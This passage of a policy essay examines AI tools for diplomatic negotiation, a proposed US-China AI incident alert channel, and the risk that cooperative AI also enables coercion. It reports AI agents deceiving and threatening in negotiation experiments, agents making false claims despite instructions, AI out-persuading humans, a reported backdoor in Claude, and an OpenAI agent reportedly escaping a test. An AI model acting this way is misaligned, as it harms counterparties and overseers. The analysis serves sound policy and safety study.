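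The people who run ComplexChaos, the start-up that co-led the trial, wrote the article. It doesn't give the number of participants, so 91 percent could mean ten people out of eleven. It also mentions no comparison group, and the figures come from feedback after the sessions. The negotiators were trying to find common ground with each other, so they had less reason to bluff than they would have with an opponent. The trial is mildly encouraging for tools that help a coalition prepare, but not for tools that mediate between rivals.

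Staff from the World Trade Organization belong to a group in Geneva exploring similar tools, but the article mentions no trial in trade talks.

### Optimistic officials and doubtful builders

A speaker on a panel summarised by Digital Watch presented a survey in which over 90 percent of public servants were optimistic about AI's potential, but most pilots lacked systematic evaluation. Evidence specific to negotiators may come from the AI Negotiation Forum, which brings together practitioners and researchers. Since first meeting in 2026, it has been surveying negotiators worldwide about how AI is changing their judgement, teamwork and skills.

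Participants in the Seoul workshop on AI and democracy were less confident. They mostly expected today's cooperation tools to fail under real political incentives. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that they cast 1,165 votes, about 20 each, and disagreed most with a prediction that by 2036 people would be better off leaving decisions to AI agents.

A vote like this is weak evidence about the future, and the workshop wasn't about diplomacy. But some of the voters build these tools and had good reason to be hopeful. Governments in a serious dispute also have stronger incentives to misuse a tool than most citizens in a local debate.

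### Secrecy and suppliers

A rich ministry can pay for a secure system to keep its files from outsiders, as the State Department did. But TMF describes the material to be protected as sensitive but unclassified. Negotiating instructions are often classified, so such a system may still exclude the files that a bargaining tool needs most.

Small states could share the cost of the tools through a regional organisation. Atalan and colleagues also recommend that NGOs, international organisations and foreign ministries form partnerships to adopt the tools securely. But members of a regional organisation also negotiate against each other, so each would need its own locked section of the system that the operator couldn't read.

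Dependence on a supplier is harder to fix. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. The State Department moved its chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The chatbot's built-in knowledge then ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. Staff who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them. Anyone using the chatbot to prepare for talks that week would have lost about a year of background information unless they supplied newer documents.

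Foreign users have even less control. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* mentions that the Trump administration pressured Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A ministry in a third country could lose its negotiation tool because of a dispute in which it had no part.

A ministry can keep a supplier from cutting off its access by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines. But some of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a government that distrusts China may not want to use one on its files. The safest arrangement is probably to keep two models from different countries ready and test both regularly on the ministry's own tasks. This costs more, but a sudden ban on one model would then disrupt work for hours rather than weeks.

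### Trust, blame and skill

A government may also suspect that a tool favours whoever made it. Slunkin wants the State Department to help develop the world's most sophisticated negotiation models, and he argues that its AI platform would give American diplomats a huge advantage over their competitors. Foreign governments would then have good reason to turn down a mediation tool from Washington. Promising an advantage helps developers raise money at home but makes other governments less likely to trust the tool. The acid rain model avoided this problem because its builders had funding from both East and West. No AI tool for diplomacy seems to have had similar backing.

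Politicians also have to answer for the result. When Kazakhstan's prime minister watched an AI system write cabinet minutes and assign tasks, he asked, "So what will we do?" A minister who signs a treaty needs to give parliament a better reason than that the software recommended it. Team Mirai requires citizens to confirm the AI's summary, and a ministry could similarly require a named official to confirm any statement of the country's position before sending it. But busy people soon learn to click "confirm" without reading.

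A more speculative worry is that diplomats will lose negotiating skill. Junior diplomats learn to negotiate partly by reading files and writing drafts, which is the work AI takes over first. One answer is to use AI for practice, as with the hackathon's training chatbots. A ministry can also hold regular exercises without AI to see whether its staff are getting worse. Slunkin's proposal to make promotion depend partly on successful use of AI could make the problem worse, because it would reward officers for using a tool even where their own judgement was better.

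### The US–China alert channel

The last obstacle is that both sides must consent to a shared tool, and that consent is especially hard to get from the United States and China. In 2026, however, the two governments agreed to something for which they could use such a tool.

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University, and then held none for more than two years. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Leaving them out was probably sensible, since a dispute over chips could have blocked the proposal.

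Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel, along with a regular dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

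After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

Bessent's words leave the agreement's scope unclear. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single truck to hit, while the second might not. If Chinese and American officials remember different versions, each side could later accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

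### A tool that both governments could accept

An AI mediator between Washington and Beijing is unrealistic for now, because neither government would tell it anything important. Each also distrusts the other's technology. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Claude and that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

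A shared glossary with a program that compares texts is much more plausible. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. They would have plenty to discuss:

| Term | What the two governments would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Safety incident | The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Does the term include a break-in where the AI system worked as intended? |
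| Serious | Does this depend on injuries, money lost, or the number of computers affected? |
| Frontier model | Is this a matter of computing power, test results, or a list of names? |
| Human involvement | Does a person approve each strike, or only the general plan? |
| Major military action | Does a cyberattack on a power grid count? |

The glossary could then support the alert channel in five steps:

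1. The governments agree on a one-page alert form with the same fields in both languages. The fields cover what happened, when, whether it is still going on, what the sender doesn't know, and what it wants the other side to do.
2. A duty officer fills in the form and sends it immediately, in the sender's language.
3. Each government translates the form with its own model on its own machines.
4. The sender forwards its translation, and a simple program with open code compares the two and flags any field where they differ or depart from the glossary.
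5. Linguists from both sides sort out the flagged fields by phone.

The tool can't delay an alert because the form goes out before anyone checks the translation. Neither government has to trust the other's model or reveal its reservation point. A glossary also adds no new guardrails, which Trump said in September he was reluctant to add, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

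The idea also fits Xiao's suggestions, which include emergency contact points, incident reporting and common ways to classify risks. Xiao works at Tsinghua University and does not speak for the Chinese government, which had not published its own goals for the dialogue by early September.

Xiao warns that one country might mistake a malfunction for an attack. But the form cannot make an alert believable, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. The form should therefore have a field for evidence that is hard to fake or requires a sacrifice, such as system logs or an offer to shut the system down. The governments would have to decide in advance how much they were willing to show.

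The two governments should talk directly through the channel, without a host, but the glossary meetings and joint exercises need one. China's new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai wouldn't suit the US government, because some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative. Xiao suggests meeting in third countries or online. Switzerland is the obvious choice, because both governments have already held AI talks in Geneva, and Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* notes that Switzerland is due to host the next global AI summit. A Swiss university could maintain the glossary and publish the program's code, preferably with Swiss money so that it doesn't depend on either government for funding.

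### A path to adoption

Once a tool has passed its trials, it can spread in stages. Each stage requires a little more trust than the last and can fail in its own way.

1. **One team.** A negotiating team uses the tool on public documents, and keeping it running is part of somebody's job. It is failing if use collapses when its maker leaves, or if staff go back to pasting files into a public chatbot.
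2. **The whole ministry.** The tool moves to secure machines and gets a regular budget and a backup model. It is failing if thousands of people have accounts but no negotiator can name a decision that the tool affected.
3. **Allies.** A group of countries uses it to prepare a joint position, as in Bonn. It is failing if members enter only their public positions and settle the real ones in the corridor.
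4. **A friendly counterpart.** Two governments use it on a minor dispute, each with full access to the code. It is failing if one side sends only technicians, or asks to change the rules whenever it dislikes a result.
5. **A rival.** The governments rehearse with invented cases before using it for real. It is failing if officials settle everything by phone and fill in the forms afterwards.

The United States and China could skip to the last stage with the alert form, because it contains no secrets. For a first rehearsal, they could adapt an incident that Xiao describes. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open Chinese model helped to contain it. After that, they could send a short test alert every month with almost no effort. If replies start taking days instead of minutes, or stop whenever Washington announces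 new sanctions, the channel probably won't work in an emergency.

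## Whether the work helps cooperation or strengthens coercion

A tool that helps two governments reach a deal can also help one threaten the other, or help both make a deal at a third country's expense. The people who propose these tools know about this risk. In bargaining, a *dual-use capability* is one that serves cooperation and also coercion, deception or collusion. Export-control officials used the term *dual-use* during the Cold War for goods with both civilian and military purposes.

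### How better cooperation can do harm

Sometimes an agreement itself causes harm. Dafoe and colleagues point out that bidders can cooperate to rig an auction, and that a country that becomes more united may become more dangerous to its rivals. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland between them, a deal that would have scored very well on a measure that counted only the two governments' joint gain.

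Forethought worries particularly about tools that keep secrets, because they could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Plotters have to find out who would join them without alerting anyone who wouldn't. A mediation tool that reveals the parties' answers only if both accept would protect plotters as well as it protects a government's reservation point.

Learning to cooperate can also produce the ability to coerce. A tool that works out what a rival needs most also reveals which loss would hurt the rival most. Dafoe and colleagues add that cooperation often relies on coercion, which makes it hard to develop one without the other. In the earlier sanctions dispute, A is more likely to keep admitting inspectors if B can reimpose sanctions when A shuts them out. A tool that refused to help with any threat couldn't draft the clause that lets B reimpose sanctions.

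### Four versions of one negotiation

Suppose a deal between A and B is worth 100 in total, and each side gets 30 if the talks fail. Without any tool, they reach a deal 60 percent of the time and split it equally, so each gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 on average. The table compares this with three tools.

| Case | Chance of a deal | Split of the deal (A–B) | Disagreement outcomes (A, B) | A expects | B expects | Total |
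|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 50–50 | 30, 30 | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Shared tool | 80% | 50–50 | 30, 30 | 46 | 46 | 92 |
| A's private bargaining tool | 70% | 60–40 | 30, 30 | 51 | 37 | 88 |
| A's threat tool | 60% | 57.5–42.5 | 30, 15 | 46.5 | 31.5 | 78 |

The threat tool finds ways to hurt B if the talks fail, such as a tariff on B's most important export. This cuts B's disagreement outcome to 15. A deal is now worth 55 more than no deal (100 − 30 − 15). If the two sides split that surplus equally, A gets 57.5 and B gets 42.5. The total falls because the talks still fail 40 percent of the time, and A then carries out its threat.

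These figures are invented, but they show why a funder can't judge a tool by its joint gain alone. A's private bargaining tool raises the total from 84 to 88 but leaves B 5 points worse off. A funder can't rely on A's preferences either, because A does best with the private tool and slightly better with the threat tool than with the shared one.

Fear might make B more willing to sign, but the chance of a deal would have to rise to about 71 percent to bring the total back to 84. B would still be worse off than with no tool unless that chance rose to about 98 percent.

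A shared tool can also become a tool for making threats, for example if A copies its model of B and uses it to choose sanctions. If the chance of this is 40 percent, the expected total is 86.4, still better than with no tool, but B can expect only 40.2 and should refuse to take part. On these figures, B should refuse whenever it puts the chance of misuse above about 28 percent. A has no such reason to refuse, since it gets at least 46 whether or not the tool is misused.

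The table also leaves out the effects on everyone except A and B. Each extra deal raises their combined total from 60 to 100. If it harms other countries by more than 40, even the shared tool does more harm than good.

### Modelling the other side

Estimating a counterpart's priorities makes trades easier to find, but armed forces want this ability for other reasons. In February 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, asked companies for new ways to model how an adversary sees a situation and predict what it will do. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2025), the Kallisti programme is meant to help officials find the best strategies for "deterring or incentivizing" adversaries, which covers threats as well as offers.

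In one test, AI agents gained little from knowing what the other side wanted. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the sale of a car on ten terms, such as price, delivery and warranty, and told the buyer, the seller, both or neither which terms mattered most to the other side. When both knew, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal contract is worth 1. When only the seller knew, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller understood the buyer's priorities, judging by its reasoning, but tended to accommodate them without getting enough in return.

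This is only mildly reassuring. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at exploiting what they know. In some procedures, an ordinary program can already exploit such knowledge. In the Adjusted Winner example, A needed only B's figures and some arithmetic to take 14 points from B.

A developer can reduce the danger by limiting the model's data. A package search needs data on B's priorities and disagreement outcome, but not on what would make that outcome worse. A model without data on B's fuel reserves or its most fragile industries is much less useful for choosing threats, though a government could add that data itself.

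### Persuasion

AI is now better than skilled people at changing minds in a text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, people discussed a British policy question and rated their agreement before and after. Elite debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

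In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from the volume of what it writes. AI averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Opinions moved further when a persuader made more factual claims, and listeners were poor at telling which claims were false.

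A diplomat with instructions from home would probably be harder to persuade than the people in these experiments, who were talking to strangers about questions they didn't have to negotiate. But Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators might also be more persuasive than the people they tested. A more likely target is the public that has to accept a deal. In the earlier territory dispute, A's parliament would ratify nothing below 0.6 of the land. If B used chatbots to persuade A's voters to accept 0.5, B could get a better deal at A's expense. But if the parliament insisted on at least 0.8, no deal was possible, and the same campaign might prevent a war. A's government would probably call the campaign foreign interference in both cases.

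Such a campaign would be far more effective in the week before a ratification vote than at the start of the talks, because the effects of persuasion fade. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Commitments and threats

Being able to make binding commitments would solve many of the commitment problems that lead to war, but it would also make threats more believable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its course for newcomers, assigns the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda as reading on this danger, including what the agenda calls commitment races. Suppose A and B can each give an AI delegate an unchangeable instruction to impose sanctions unless its side gets 60 percent of the deal. Whichever side does this first and lets the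 other see it has the advantage, because the other must then accept those terms or suffer the sanctions. Both therefore have a reason to hurry, and if they give the instruction at the same time, both sets of sanctions begin.

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025–2026 to develop practical ways of measuring AI systems' coercive capabilities and to model the risks at different levels. The grant is well under half of what the foundation gave the Harvard project on humanitarian negotiation. The foundation also gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 kronor to study the risks that interacting AI agents may pose to international peace and security.

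The closest thing to a result so far is *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which Hatz co-wrote, although the paper doesn't credit the grant. In the study, pairs of AI agents had to arrange a meeting for their users. One agent had instructions either to negotiate fairly or to get its preferred time by persuasion, deception or threats.

| The agent's instructions | Got its preferred time | No meeting arranged |
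|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | – |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Threaten | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Threats often worked, but so many talks failed that most of the gain was lost. Failures were most common when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the first agent rejected. The talks with threats were also limited to eight turns instead of twelve, so the 44.7 percent failure rate may be too high.

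The earlier example assumed that threats leave the chance of a deal at 60 percent. If they lowered it to 50 percent, A could expect 43.75, barely more than with no tool, and the total would fall to 72.5. Below about 44 percent, A would be better off without the tool. So even a selfish government has a reason to be careful with threats. But an agent that can't agree on a meeting loses very little, whereas a small state under threat may not be able to withstand a breakdown in talks.

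Lies worked better than threats and seldom ended the talks. Smith and colleagues found something similar when one agent needed another's approval for a proposal. The approving agent usually recognised and dismissed threats, but false claims often swayed it. A ministry that finds its AI delegate resists threats shouldn't assume it will also detect lies.

### Translation and package search

Translation is probably the safest of these capabilities. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at *cheap talk*, messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody, favours cooperation over coercion because listeners can ignore a channel that isn't helping them. Better translation makes both offers and threats clearer, but it can't make the threatened harm worse.

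A tool that searches for packages can lead to any of the three cases. A shared search raises the chance of a deal, while a private one lets A hide the packages that suit B better. With a different objective, much the same program could search thousands of combinations of tariffs and export bans for the one that does the most harm to B and the least to A. A funder who reads only the search code would miss this danger, which comes from the objective and the data.

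### Would someone build them anyway?

One defence of this work is that the tools will be built whatever any one group does. Forethought thinks their development is close to inevitable, and that without early work by careful people, they would be developed with less attention to the risks. In a personal post, *Cooperative AI*, a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff accepts that the capabilities needed for cooperation are the same ones needed for deception and extortion, but adds that people outside the field are already developing them.

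If this is right, a project does little extra harm by building a dangerous tool and little extra good by speeding up a helpful one. In the example, bringing the shared tool forward by a year adds 8 points to each negotiation held that year and nothing afterwards. If the same research also brings a threat tool forward by a year, each negotiation where A uses it is 6 points worse in total than with no tool.

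The defence works better as a reason to influence which version of a tool governments use. Suppose companies would otherwise sell A a private bargaining tool, and a project gets both governments to use a shared one instead. The total rises by only 4, from 88 to 92, but B gains 9, and the benefit lasts as long as both governments keep using the shared tool. A loses 5, so the project should expect A to resist.

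### If everyone has one

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate usually make the world better off. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that with wide access these benefits will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. They also argue that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train. Finally, they argue that large cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic ones. This last argument is the weakest for diplomacy, because many large states grew by conquest.

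The chess argument applies to private bargaining tools but not to threat tools. If A and B both have a private bargaining tool and still reach a deal 70 percent of the time, they split the gains equally again and each can expect 44, which is more than with no tools. If both have threat tools, each gets 15 when the talks fail, so each can expect only 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 15 = 36.

Dafoe and colleagues answer that destructive capabilities also deter, and that the world hasn't seen more destruction since nuclear weapons appeared. In the example, deterrence would have to raise the chance of a deal from 60 to 77 percent just to get both sides back to 42. Weapons that leaders are terrified of using might deter that much, but tariffs and sanctions seem less likely to, since governments often impose them on each other.

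Access to AI bargaining tools can also be less equal than it looks. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in its San Francisco office where AI agents bought and sold belongings on employees' behalf. One aim, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, was to see whether stronger models would get better deals. They got better prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, and the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. A small state negotiating with an older model might likewise not realize that it was getting worse terms.

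Even if every government had the same tool, the company supplying it would have some power over them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company can decide which positions its models will argue for. If a model argued readily for one government's claim to an island but hedged about another's, the two would not get equal help from it. Forethought says that some of these tools could need a lot of computing power, and would then mostly help the wealthy by default.

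### Designs that favour cooperation

Applied to bargaining, differential development would mean speeding up capabilities that do more to help people agree than to help them threaten each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course compares this to having seat belts before fast cars. It says that what this would mean for cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer", partly because it is hard to invent protection against dangers that haven't appeared yet, just as few people would have seen the need for seat belts before the first car accidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites research on whether differential development is possible, and how far.

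Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments several parties make together, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone. A tool could therefore support only commitments that both sides have approved. For example, it would help enforce one state's agreed right to reimpose sanctions if the other breaks the deal, but not a threat to impose sanctions unless the other gives in. This would limit coercion but not end it, because a strong state could still use threats to get the other side to sign.

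Dafoe and colleagues also mention trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. These should help an honest government more than a bluffing one. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation or in widely available charter tech, software that looks for loopholes in draft rules. People plotting a coup are unlikely to use a tool that others can watch. But governments with secrets would avoid it too, so the tools that are hardest to misuse may help least in the most dangerous disputes.

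Developers might also be able to train models not to make threats. Across all of Smith and colleagues' coercion tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a threat in only 4 of 2,240 runs. In the tests where an agent needed approval, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats nearly every time. But the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes between what a system can do and what it tends to do. A government that wants help with threats can choose a different model or retrain an open one. Instructions aren't a reliable safeguard either. Agents told to persuade without making anything up still made false claims in 57 percent of the approval tests.

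Forethought says it isn't yet confident which versions are best and hasn't seen convincing analysis from anyone else. For now, translation and openly run mediation seem reasonable to pursue. A private model of the other side is riskier, especially if only the stronger state has it, and it's probably better not to build tools for making one-sided commitments.

### A funder's checklist

Suppose a university asks a foundation to pay for a tool that models a rival government's priorities and searches for packages. The foundation could ask these questions before it pays, and again at every renewal:

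1. Who gets access? The team should list the users and say what the tool will cost to run. A private tool can be fair if it helps a small state catch up with a rival that already has one. If only the stronger state would have it, the foundation should ask for a version that both sides can use, with the same model and the same computing budget.
2. Whose disagreement outcome changes? The tool should make deals likelier or better without making failure more painful for anyone. The foundation should read the list of data sources and ask why any of them describes the rival's weak points.
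3. Who is absent? The team should estimate whether extra deals would cost outsiders more than the parties gain. If the tool keeps secrets, the team should also explain how a cartel or a group of coup plotters might use it.
4. What should the team publish? The Cooperative AI Foundation advises caution and a second opinion from safety-minded colleagues, because publication is often irreversible. Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code and 24 sample conversations. They kept the other transcripts back, partly because someone could use transcripts marked with their effect on opinion to train more persuasive AI. A bargaining project could likewise publish a shared tool's code and test results but keep its model of a particular government private. The team should settle this before taking money from a funder that requires full publication, as the Foresight Institute does.
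5. When should the work stop? The foundation should write the conditions into the grant and pay in stages, so that it still has some control if things go wrong. One condition could be that the users ask for data that is mainly useful for threats. Another could be that testers easily turn the shared version into a threat tool. The team should also run exercises that compare what each side can expect with the tool and without it, and stop if the weaker side does worse with it. If B is the weaker side in the example, this rule would let the shared tool continue and stop A's private one, even though the private one raises the total to 88.
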